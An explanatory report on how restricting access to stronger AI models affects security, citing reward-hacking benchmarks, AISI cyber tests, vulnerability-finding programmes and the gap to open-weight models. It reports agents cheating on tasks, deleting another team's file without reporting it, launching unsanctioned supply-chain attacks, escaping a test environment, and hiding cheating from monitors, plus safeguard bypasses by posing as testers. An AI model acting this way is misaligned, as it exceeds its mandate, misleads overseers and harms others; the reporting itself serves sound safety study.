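Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with a test of reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task or score well on it. It tests agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Gray Swan gives each agent 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent whose job was to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

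Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, almost eight times as often. We can't tell from this pair how much of the gap comes from Flash being less capable, so we can't assume that users moved to a weaker model would see a similar increase in cheating. Flash also comes from an earlier generation and from Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and Google may have trained it quite differently.

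Cheating rates generally differ less among models of the same age. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, practically the same rate. Claude Fable 5.2 and the less capable Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, whereas the older Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%. Google's models did vary within one generation. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose name suggests it is smaller than Neon, came out six days earlier and cheated in 18.6% of runs. All these figures are imprecise. The true rate for Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

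A less capable model may also cheat more because it finds the same work harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the program that graded the work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that safety training prevents cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a weaker model would start cheating on easier tasks, and restricted users who gave it the work they used to give a stronger model would see more cheating.

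In another OpenAI test, the weaker model was less likely to get round a restriction in its environment despite a warning. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Luna did so in 15.9% of cases and GPT-6 Sol in 28%. In the previous series, the rates were 27% for Luna and 34% for Sol. Luna may be more likely to follow restrictions, or it may just be worse at finding a way round them. OpenAI warned that the models sometimes recognised the test or mistook the restriction for a prompt injection, so the rates may not carry over to real work.

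When agents work in teams, one agent's cheating can lead others to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, though they rarely cheated alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

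This could make partial restrictions riskier than they look. If a safeguard moves only one agent in a team to a weaker model, that agent might introduce a cheat that the stronger agents then copy. Vaid did not test teams that mix stronger and weaker models, so this is a guess.

### When the stronger model does more damage

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated cybersecurity evaluation and published the results in September 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. Astra sometimes went beyond its task and launched supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. It did so more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. No real system was at risk, because another AI model simulated everything Astra did.

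A stronger model's attacks are also more likely to work. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network that the institute built without deliberately planting a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra broke in 11 times, and a technical fault stopped its twelfth test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

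Such behaviour has already caused trouble outside simulations. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A less capable model might have been as inclined to cheat but unable to escape.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI's concern that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often than before. More capable models may also hide their cheating better. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and treats its counts as minimums because this monitor may have missed some cases. If stronger models are harder to catch, comparisons will understate how often they cheat relative to weaker ones.

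Restricted users may therefore be safer in some ways, especially if they have the strong model behind stricter filters. AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity classifiers for the supply-chain test because OpenAI designed them to block this sort of activity. Filters that block a user's request for an attack can also stop the model from starting one on its own. A vetted user with looser filters gets more help but loses some of that protection. AISI's results don't show how much the filters would have prevented.

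Changes to an agent's environment can protect users of any model. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple measures that made shortcuts harder to exploit cut the rate of cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed just as many tasks. A company limited to a weaker model could probably make up for some of the model's faults this way, if its staff knew how.

### How long bad code lasts

Prompt injection stops being a problem once a user moves to a better model, apart from damage already done. But insecure code keeps running after the programmer has changed models, and even after the provider has withdrawn the model that wrote it.

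In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated that security flaws in large open-source projects existed for more than four years on average before somebody fixed them. The average ranged from about two years in Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL. In an extreme case, the Shellshock flaw, in a program that runs commands on many servers, dated from 1989, but nobody reported it until 2014.

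These figures include only flaws that somebody found. They also come from well-known projects with many contributors, whereas a small firm's booking system may never get a security review. But the study predates AI tools that can search a whole program for flaws in hours, which may shorten these lifetimes considerably.

A brief restriction could affect security long after it ends. Suppose a restriction is in force for a year, and restricted users write 1,000 programs in that time. If the weaker model leaves a serious flaw in 22% of them and the stronger one would have done so in 19%, the restriction results in 30 extra flawed programs. If programmers fix such flaws at a steady rate and the average flaw lasts four years, about 11 of the 30 programs will still be flawed four years after they were written. The three-point difference is invented, but any increase in flaws would persist in the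 same way.

Restoring access to the stronger model wouldn't by itself fix the code the weaker one wrote. Somebody would have to ask the stronger model to check programs that appear to work, and the history of export-grade cipher suites suggests that many people wouldn't. By then, other programmers may also have copied the code, and if it is public, companies may have used it to train new models. A provider that recorded which model wrote each piece of code could at least tell customers which code to check first.

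A weaker model could cause lasting harm, even without an attacker who can force a downgrade, if it writes worse code and its users keep that code. It is well established that users keep the code, but not that weaker models write worse code.

### A study that could settle the question

None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of a mandated tier, because the models differ in more than capability and nobody assigned them to users at random. Vaid's experiments offer a better design. In one set, groups of agents differed only in the label on a teammate's cheat, so the label must have caused any difference in their behavior.

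A similar trial could assign programmers at random to one of four versions:

- the strongest model with ordinary safeguards
- the same model with stricter safeguards
- a smaller model of the same age, trained by the same methods
- an older model, of the kind that providers use as a fallback.

Comparing the first group with the second would show the effect of the safeguards, and comparing it with the third would show the effect of capability. The fourth group would show how much less secure users become when the weaker model is also out of date. Every group would do the same tasks, including some in which the model reads planted prompt injections. Testers would then try to break into the resulting programs without knowing which model wrote each one, which is more reliable than having another AI model grade the programs.

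The trial would need roughly 2,800 independent programs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the share of flawed programs from 19% to 22%. The researchers would also have to follow the code for several years to learn how many of the extra flaws survive.

Real restrictions also change what people do, which a trial with fixed groups would not measure. Some restricted users would switch to another company's model, some would download an open-weight one, and some would write the code themselves. Half of each group should therefore be free to use other tools, as people under a real rule would be.

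Providers could get some evidence sooner from their own records. A safeguard classifier typically scores each request and blocks those above a threshold. The strong model answers requests just below the threshold, while the fallback model answers nearly identical requests just above it. Comparing the code the two models produce would come close to a randomized experiment. It would cover only requests that look somewhat dangerous, but those include much of the security work where mistakes matter most.

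## What restriction does to defenders and attackers

A weaker model may add flaws to new code. Restriction also affects old code, because the strongest models can find flaws that have been there for years. Security staff who can't use those models will find and repair fewer of these flaws, and an attacker who later gets a comparable model can exploit the ones that remain.

The damage can reach people who were never restricted, because so much software is shared. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have used the flaw to forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. If only restricted users had been checking wolfSSL, the owners of those devices might have stayed exposed, whatever their nationality. Companies also depend on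 each other's networks, so an attacker who breaks into a poorly protected supplier can often reach its customers too.

But sharing helps restricted users too. Once wolfSSL's developers had repaired the flaw, the update protected people who had no access to Mythos. Restriction therefore does more harm to software that no vetted user checks, such as a company's own programs or a product sold mainly in a country whose developers lack access, than to software that vetted users are already checking for everyone.

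### What the restricted models found

In the first month of Project Glasswing, about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 rated high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but effort alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

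OpenAI has published fewer numbers for Daybreak. Its own researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for approved specialists, to examine V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. They found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to escape one of V8's protective barriers, and Google issued a fix. OpenAI also reported more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system, three critical flaws in a database and at least five flaws in a mobile operating system. In August it was still working with developers to fix these flaws. The results show what the model can do, but give little evidence of what Daybreak's outside members have achieved with it.

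In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true" and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic says that public models can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and are worse at exploiting them. If Schneier is right, the restriction does little to hurt defenders or stop attackers.

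### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Anthropic also runs its own scans of open-source software and reports what it finds to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November on a public dashboard.

| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
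| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much lower figure, 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are the flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which the maintainers have published a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck also wrote that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes in two months. But Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 that Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported for September.

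The total of 37,966 is a poor basis for a success rate because it includes every flaw Claude suspected, whether or not anyone has checked it (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of these findings and judged 94.2% to be real, including duplicates and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix.

Maintainers have been less impressed. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. Among those that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

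The main obstacle is a shortage of people to check and fix software flaws. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In May Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. That is more than three times the number of open-source fixes Anthropic knew of in November, though the flaws may have been easier to repair. Many defenders would therefore gain more from extra staff than from a stronger model, and a restriction harms them less than one might expect from the number of flaws Mythos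 found. It does more harm to an organisation like Mozilla, which can fix hundreds of flaws once it knows about them.

### Who was left out

The June 2026 order also deprived American security teams of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Cody argued in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that this did little for national security because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had broadly similar skills, stayed available. According to Goniomma's *Washington yanks Anthropic's Fable 5 offline* (2026), security researchers wrote an open letter calling the order dangerous and noting that the same jailbreaks worked on other models.

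There seems to be no public count of the flaws that went unfound or unrepaired during the shutdown. The shutdown lasted 18 days, and software makers have traditionally had 90 days to fix a reported flaw before the finder publishes it, so most of the harm was probably temporary. The argument that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good also implies that defenders had a reasonable substitute.

Security teams abroad waited longer because the first release of GPT-5.6, later in June, was open only to selected partners in the United States, according to eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Even after the public launch, leading models refused many defenders' requests at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. For these defenders, admission to a vetted programme could matter more than their choice of model.

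TechCrunch reported on 19 August that some researchers outside the United States and Europe had lost access to Daybreak. OpenAI says on its support pages that it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and invited people to apply again under the current requirements, but didn't promise to restore their access. Its explanation suggests that the faulty process had approved people who didn't meet the requirements, but OpenAI doesn't say which requirements or name any country.

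In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported losing access more than a month after being approved. When they verified their identity again, the system marked them ineligible, and support staff said they couldn't change the result. OpenAI's support pages confirm that applicants can't retry or appeal. A defender who is wrongly rejected therefore has no obvious way to get access and can't find out what was wrong.

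Money for defenders also went to Americans first. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, most of it for organisations that can't afford large security teams, such as water companies and community banks. It started with US operators, aimed to use up the subsidised access within six months and said it would extend the offer to partner countries in the coming weeks. Starting with the US was understandable after recent attacks on American water systems, but a small water company in a country outside the programme faces the same attackers and probably has less money to defend itself.

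Restricted organisations can still get some of the benefit indirectly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how approved security firms, including international ones such as Capgemini, Sophos and NCC Group, use the models on behalf of their customers, who never get access themselves. This helps companies that can pay for a security firm, but not a volunteer who maintains a popular library alone. Anthropic also widened access in October, when it merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

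### What attackers could do with the same models

The slow pace of repair is also an argument for restriction. An attacker often needs only one unrepaired flaw to get in, and doesn't have to wait for a maintainer to check a finding or write a fix. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. It said that if somebody released one without such safeguards, almost anyone in the world could soon exploit flawed software far more cheaply.

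Attackers had already used a less capable model for real intrusions. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers got round the safeguards by posing as a security firm running authorised tests. Cody cites the case as evidence that export restrictions can't work, since nothing in the requests distinguished attack from defence. But the case also supports vetted access, because a provider that checks who its customers are doesn't have to judge their intent from their requests alone.

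AISI's tests provide the best public evidence of the capabilities that restriction now withholds. In the spring, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. One was a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 later completed that attack in one of ten attempts.

By December those tests were no longer hard enough. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network, which had strengthened defences, in every completed run. They had no human help and had to do original security research to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per attempt, so an attacker with $100,000 could make nearly 600 attempts at that price.

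AISI's test was easier than a real attack because the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A company with staff who watch for intruders would be harder to break into, but the test doesn't show how much harder. Many smaller organisations have nobody watching at night. Switching off the safeguards was reasonable because the test then measures what an attacker would gain from a jailbreak or an unrestricted release. AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity.

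### When a delay is worth the cost

A restriction on attackers is useful even if it eventually fails, because defenders can repair flaws in the meantime. For the same reason, people who find flaws have long given software makers time to prepare a fix before publishing the details.

That time is getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's usual 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for all others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, dates the 30-day limit to 2027 and says the timelines were cut because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. There are already signs of this, as Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

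An example with invented numbers shows when a delay is worth having. Suppose widely used software contains 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders with the strongest model repair 50 a month. A rule denies many defenders that model for a year, and total repairs fall to 30 a month. After that, everyone gets the model and the rate returns to 50. The rule also makes attackers, who would otherwise have the model from the first day, wait until they can get a comparable one elsewhere.

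We can measure the danger in flaw-months. One flaw-month is one flaw left unrepaired for one month while attackers have such a model. The table shows the total number of flaw-months until defenders have repaired every flaw.

| Invented case | Flaw-months during the year | Flaw-months afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 8,400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| Rule, attackers not delayed | 9,840 | 4,096 | 13,936 |
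| Rule, attackers delayed 3 months | 6,975 | 4,096 | 11,071 |
| Rule, attackers delayed 6 months | 4,380 | 4,096 | 8,476 |
| Rule, attackers delayed 12 months | 0 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

If the rule delays attackers by d months, exposure during the year is 9,840 − 1,000d + 15d² flaw-months. At the end of the year 640 flaws remain, compared with 400 without the rule. Defenders need another 12.8 months to repair those 640, which adds 4,096 flaw-months. Total exposure is lower than the 10,000 flaw-months without the rule only if the delay is longer than about 4.2 months.

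A three-month delay reduces exposure from 8,400 to 6,975 during the year of the rule, but it fails overall because the backlog of unrepaired flaws outlasts the rule. An AI restriction can thus cause lasting harm without leaving a weak product behind.

The answer depends heavily on how much the rule slows repairs. If a staff shortage already limits repairs, losing the model might reduce them only from 50 a month to 45. Delaying attackers by less than a month would then be enough to make the rule worthwhile. Glasswing's experience with open-source maintainers suggests that staff shortages limit many defenders in this way.

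The length of the delay matters just as much, and for some abilities it is zero. If Anthropic's tests were right, other models could already find the flaws that prompted the June order, so for that ability the order could only slow defenders down. AISI's December results suggest that a restriction on the Astra models would hold back much more, at least until attackers can use an equally good open-weight model.

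The example overstates the risk of open release by assuming that, without the rule, attackers could use the model's full ability at once. A hosted model with good safeguards would already delay them. The example also treats every flaw as equally dangerous and assumes that attackers can do nothing without the strongest model. More realistic assumptions would change the 4.2-month figure but not the basic trade-off.

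Vetted access can avoid much of the trade-off. If everyone who maintains important software had the model, repairs would continue at nearly 50 a month while attackers waited for access, and even a short delay would help. In the open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI and its supporters asked governments to expand vetted-access programmes faster, especially for suppliers of critical infrastructure. The case for restriction is therefore strongest when many defenders are approved, including people in other countries.

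### The dispute over AI code-breaking

Encryption became part of the debate over defenders and attackers again on 2 December 2026, when the NSA announced that some important cryptography was weaker than people had thought. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, new encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the government promptly and were keeping their methods secret.

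Both companies also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Nearly all their customers, including Americans, are becoming restricted users in this one subject.

The NSA may want to go further. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, says the agency was considering three measures:

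- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work.
- AI companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would be the first to see any significant findings.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Its sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of this research at the NSA's request. US clearances normally go only to citizens, so the first measure would probably exclude many of the companies' foreign researchers. Like the June order, it would restrict people by nationality inside American companies.

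OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that encryption was a special case because the government had such a strong interest in it, and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when".

A good argument for keeping the attack method secret, which doesn't apply to ordinary software flaws, is that most defenders don't need to know it. The maintainers of curl have to know exactly what is wrong before they can fix it, but a bank that uses vulnerable encryption can move to the post-quantum standards whatever the details of the attack. Publishing the method would help attackers immediately and do little for most defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, and every month of secrecy before then helps them.

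Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, objected that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this view approvingly in the statement that announced their new safeguards. They were defending their own testing of unreleased models' capabilities, but the objection also applies to their customers' research. Two companies found these weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a capable laboratory elsewhere could find them too.

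Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Castro (2026) argues more broadly in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting researchers' ability to find weaknesses could leave American consumers, companies and the government more exposed. Castro cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device proposed by the Clinton administration in 1993, whose keys the government would have held. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned the plan. Another example is a random-number standard that the NSA had secretly influenced, which the standards agency NIST withdrew after the Snowden leaks of 2013.

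These examples are most relevant to the proposal that the NSA see findings first. The agency protects American communications but also reads foreign ones, so it would sometimes have a reason to leave a weakness unrepaired, much as it had a reason to keep exported encryption weak in the 1990s.

Outside researchers also did most of the work of exposing the weak encryption that the export rules left behind. The Logjam and DROWN teams developed new attacks on widely used cryptography, the kind of work the December safeguards are meant to prevent. They did it without today's AI models, and researchers still can. But if they can't use the best models for this work, they will probably find fewer weaknesses, and the ones they miss will last longer.

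The new standards need the same scrutiny. Several depend on mathematical structures called lattices, and Castro notes that separate research by Anthropic has raised questions about the safety margins of certain lattice-based methods. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they reported to the government are unrelated to that work. Still, governments are urging everyone to adopt these standards quickly, and people usually gain confidence in a cipher only after many others have tried and failed to break it.

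A delay can't protect everything. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data. If they later find the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, they could read messages recorded before the move to new encryption, and later repairs wouldn't protect those messages.

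## How long a restricted AI version lasts

Export-grade cipher suites lasted 15 years longer than the export rules, largely because they were on machines that the software's makers didn't control. Most restricted AI models run on their providers' computers and disappear much sooner. But a weaker tier also includes the filters, identity checks and rules that decide who gets which model, and these can outlast any version. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

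### How quickly providers retire hosted models

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of retirement dates, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. By early December 2026, Anthropic had retired every Claude model released before October 2025 from the platforms it operates.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialised variants. It may give as little as two weeks' notice for preview models, and may retire any model sooner if safety or legal compliance requires it. In October it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a customer complained on OpenAI's forum that this was less than required.

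The table measures each model's life from the date in its version name, which is usually close to its release.

| Model | Version date | Shutdown | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months |
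| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-4o (oldest remaining version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months |

Even 29 months is short next to the 15 years for which servers kept the export suites.

Customers also can't overlook a retired model. Make, a company that automates office tasks, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that anything they had built on Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would stop working that day. The export suites caused no such failures, so server operators had no reason to look for them.

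A government order can end access much faster than a retirement schedule. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within about five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter. Restoring them took longer. On 30 June, Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 on its own services the next day, but said only that it would return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible".

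A provider that discovered a serious weakness in a hosted model could remove it in an afternoon. Hardly anyone was both able and motivated to remove the export cipher suites. An AI provider is able to act, but it may not want to if the weaker model is cheap to run and customers aren't complaining.

Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable 5's flagged cybersecurity requests, shows how a weaker model could remain in use. Anthropic doesn't plan to retire it before 28 May 2027, when it will be a year old. Fable 5.1, which uses the same fallback, will run until at least September. Unless Anthropic chooses a newer fallback, as it already has for biology, users with flagged requests will get answers from an increasingly outdated model.

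Vetted users have less certainty about how long they can keep their models. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice only for publicly released models. It deprecated Mythos Preview in June, meaning it no longer recommends the model and intends to retire it, but had not set a retirement date by December. OpenAI gave vetted users of its GPT-5.5 cybersecurity preview almost three months' notice, though its policy allowed as little as two weeks.

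### What keeps an old version running

Business customers often tie their software to one version of a model because a new version may answer differently and retesting takes time. Some can keep using that version after its official shutdown. Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates for Claude, and OpenAI sometimes offers developers dedicated computing capacity for a model it has otherwise shut down.

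Users may also campaign to keep an old model because they like it. VentureBeat described a "passionate user movement" to save GPT-4o. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again someday, partly because researchers can't compare models when old ones disappear. These exceptions could keep a weak hosted model in use for years, but only if a company knowingly keeps paying for the computers that run it.

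Private installations are harder to update or retire. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts among the benefits of open-weight models that a provider can't change or retire a copy someone else is running. A factory could build a model into its control software, disconnect the system from the internet to protect it from remote attackers, and leave it alone for ten years. Being offline would also keep the system from receiving improvements.

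Models on phones and laptops fall between the two. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the best models within a year. Phone makers can replace such a model through an ordinary software update, which wasn't possible for many devices in the 1990s. But manufacturers eventually stop updating old phones, and, as happened with the cipher GEA-1, a ban that covers only new devices doesn't affect those already in use.

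A device might also use a hosted model when it's online and a smaller built-in one when it's offline. The weaker model would then have to stay on the device, much as servers kept the export suites for compatibility, and any loss of connection would switch the user to it.

Certified products could keep a weak model longest. Regulators often approve medical or industrial software in a particular version, and changing the model inside may require new tests or another approval. If a government forced a manufacturer to use a weaker model abroad, the product might keep that model long after the government dropped the rule. This is a prediction based on how certification usually works, because no government has yet required such a model.

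### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap between open and closed models determines how long a restriction can keep an ability from people who ignore the rules. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap using an index that combines many tests of general ability. For each open-weight model, it identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

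China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, the unchanged model was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

No closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score before Fable 5.1 came out in September, so Kimi, a Chinese model, must have scored higher than the original Fable 5. Less than five months after the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5, anyone could download a model with a higher overall score.

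The comparison may understate how far Kimi is behind Fable 5, though. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that another index from the same testing company scores Fable 5 with its fallbacks, so blocked requests may lower its score. If the index Raschka used does the same, Fable's underlying model is further ahead than the scores suggest. Raschka's method also doesn't count companies' unreleased models.

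Hacking ability matters more here than a general score, because it was the reason for the restrictions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published on 16 October, compares models on an index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the summer, AISI separately tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

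| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
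| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much for these figures to show a trend. AISI did find a narrower gap than in its tests of models from 2025, which were 6 to 10 months behind. In its tests, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks, but one from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI was less confident in the second result because it had fewer simulated attacks than short tasks.

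A rule that keeps a model's hacking skills from attackers will therefore probably lose much of its purpose within about half a year. That delay is still useful, since the rule in the invented example of defenders repairing 1,000 flaws was worthwhile only if it delayed attackers by more than 4.2 months. But the average gap is a poor guide to the gap for any particular skill. AISI warned in the summer that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

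By September, GLM-5.3 had closed much of that gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits without human help, the ability that had led Anthropic to limit access to Mythos Preview five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's testers at CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity.

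If they are right, much of the original reason for withholding Mythos Preview is gone. Attackers can download GLM-5.3, while the public version of Fable still blocks some of defenders' cybersecurity requests. Restrictions on the newest models are better justified, because AISI's December tests of OpenAI's Astra models showed much greater abilities.

### Open weights and missing safeguards

In Anthropic's tests, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues added that GLM-5.3's abilities could also help defenders.

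Tests by organisations that don't sell AI models had similar results. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on hacking or potentially dangerous biology set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI wrote that safeguards barely affected its testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but too inconsistently to stop AISI from completing the test.

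Open-weight models are also cheap to use. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated that the same amount of text would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Withholding Mythos or Astra can't prevent that kind of attack, but delivering updates sooner would help.

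Open weights can't be recalled once released, which mostly benefits attackers. A company that uses an old open-weight model for security can switch to a better one without paying for a licence, though it may need new hardware and has to test the replacement. An attacker can remove the old model's safeguards and keep using it for as long as it is useful. The lasting problem with open-weight models may therefore be a strong attack tool that stays available, whereas with export-grade encryption it was a weak protection that nobody had removed.

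### Have restrictions moved users to open models?

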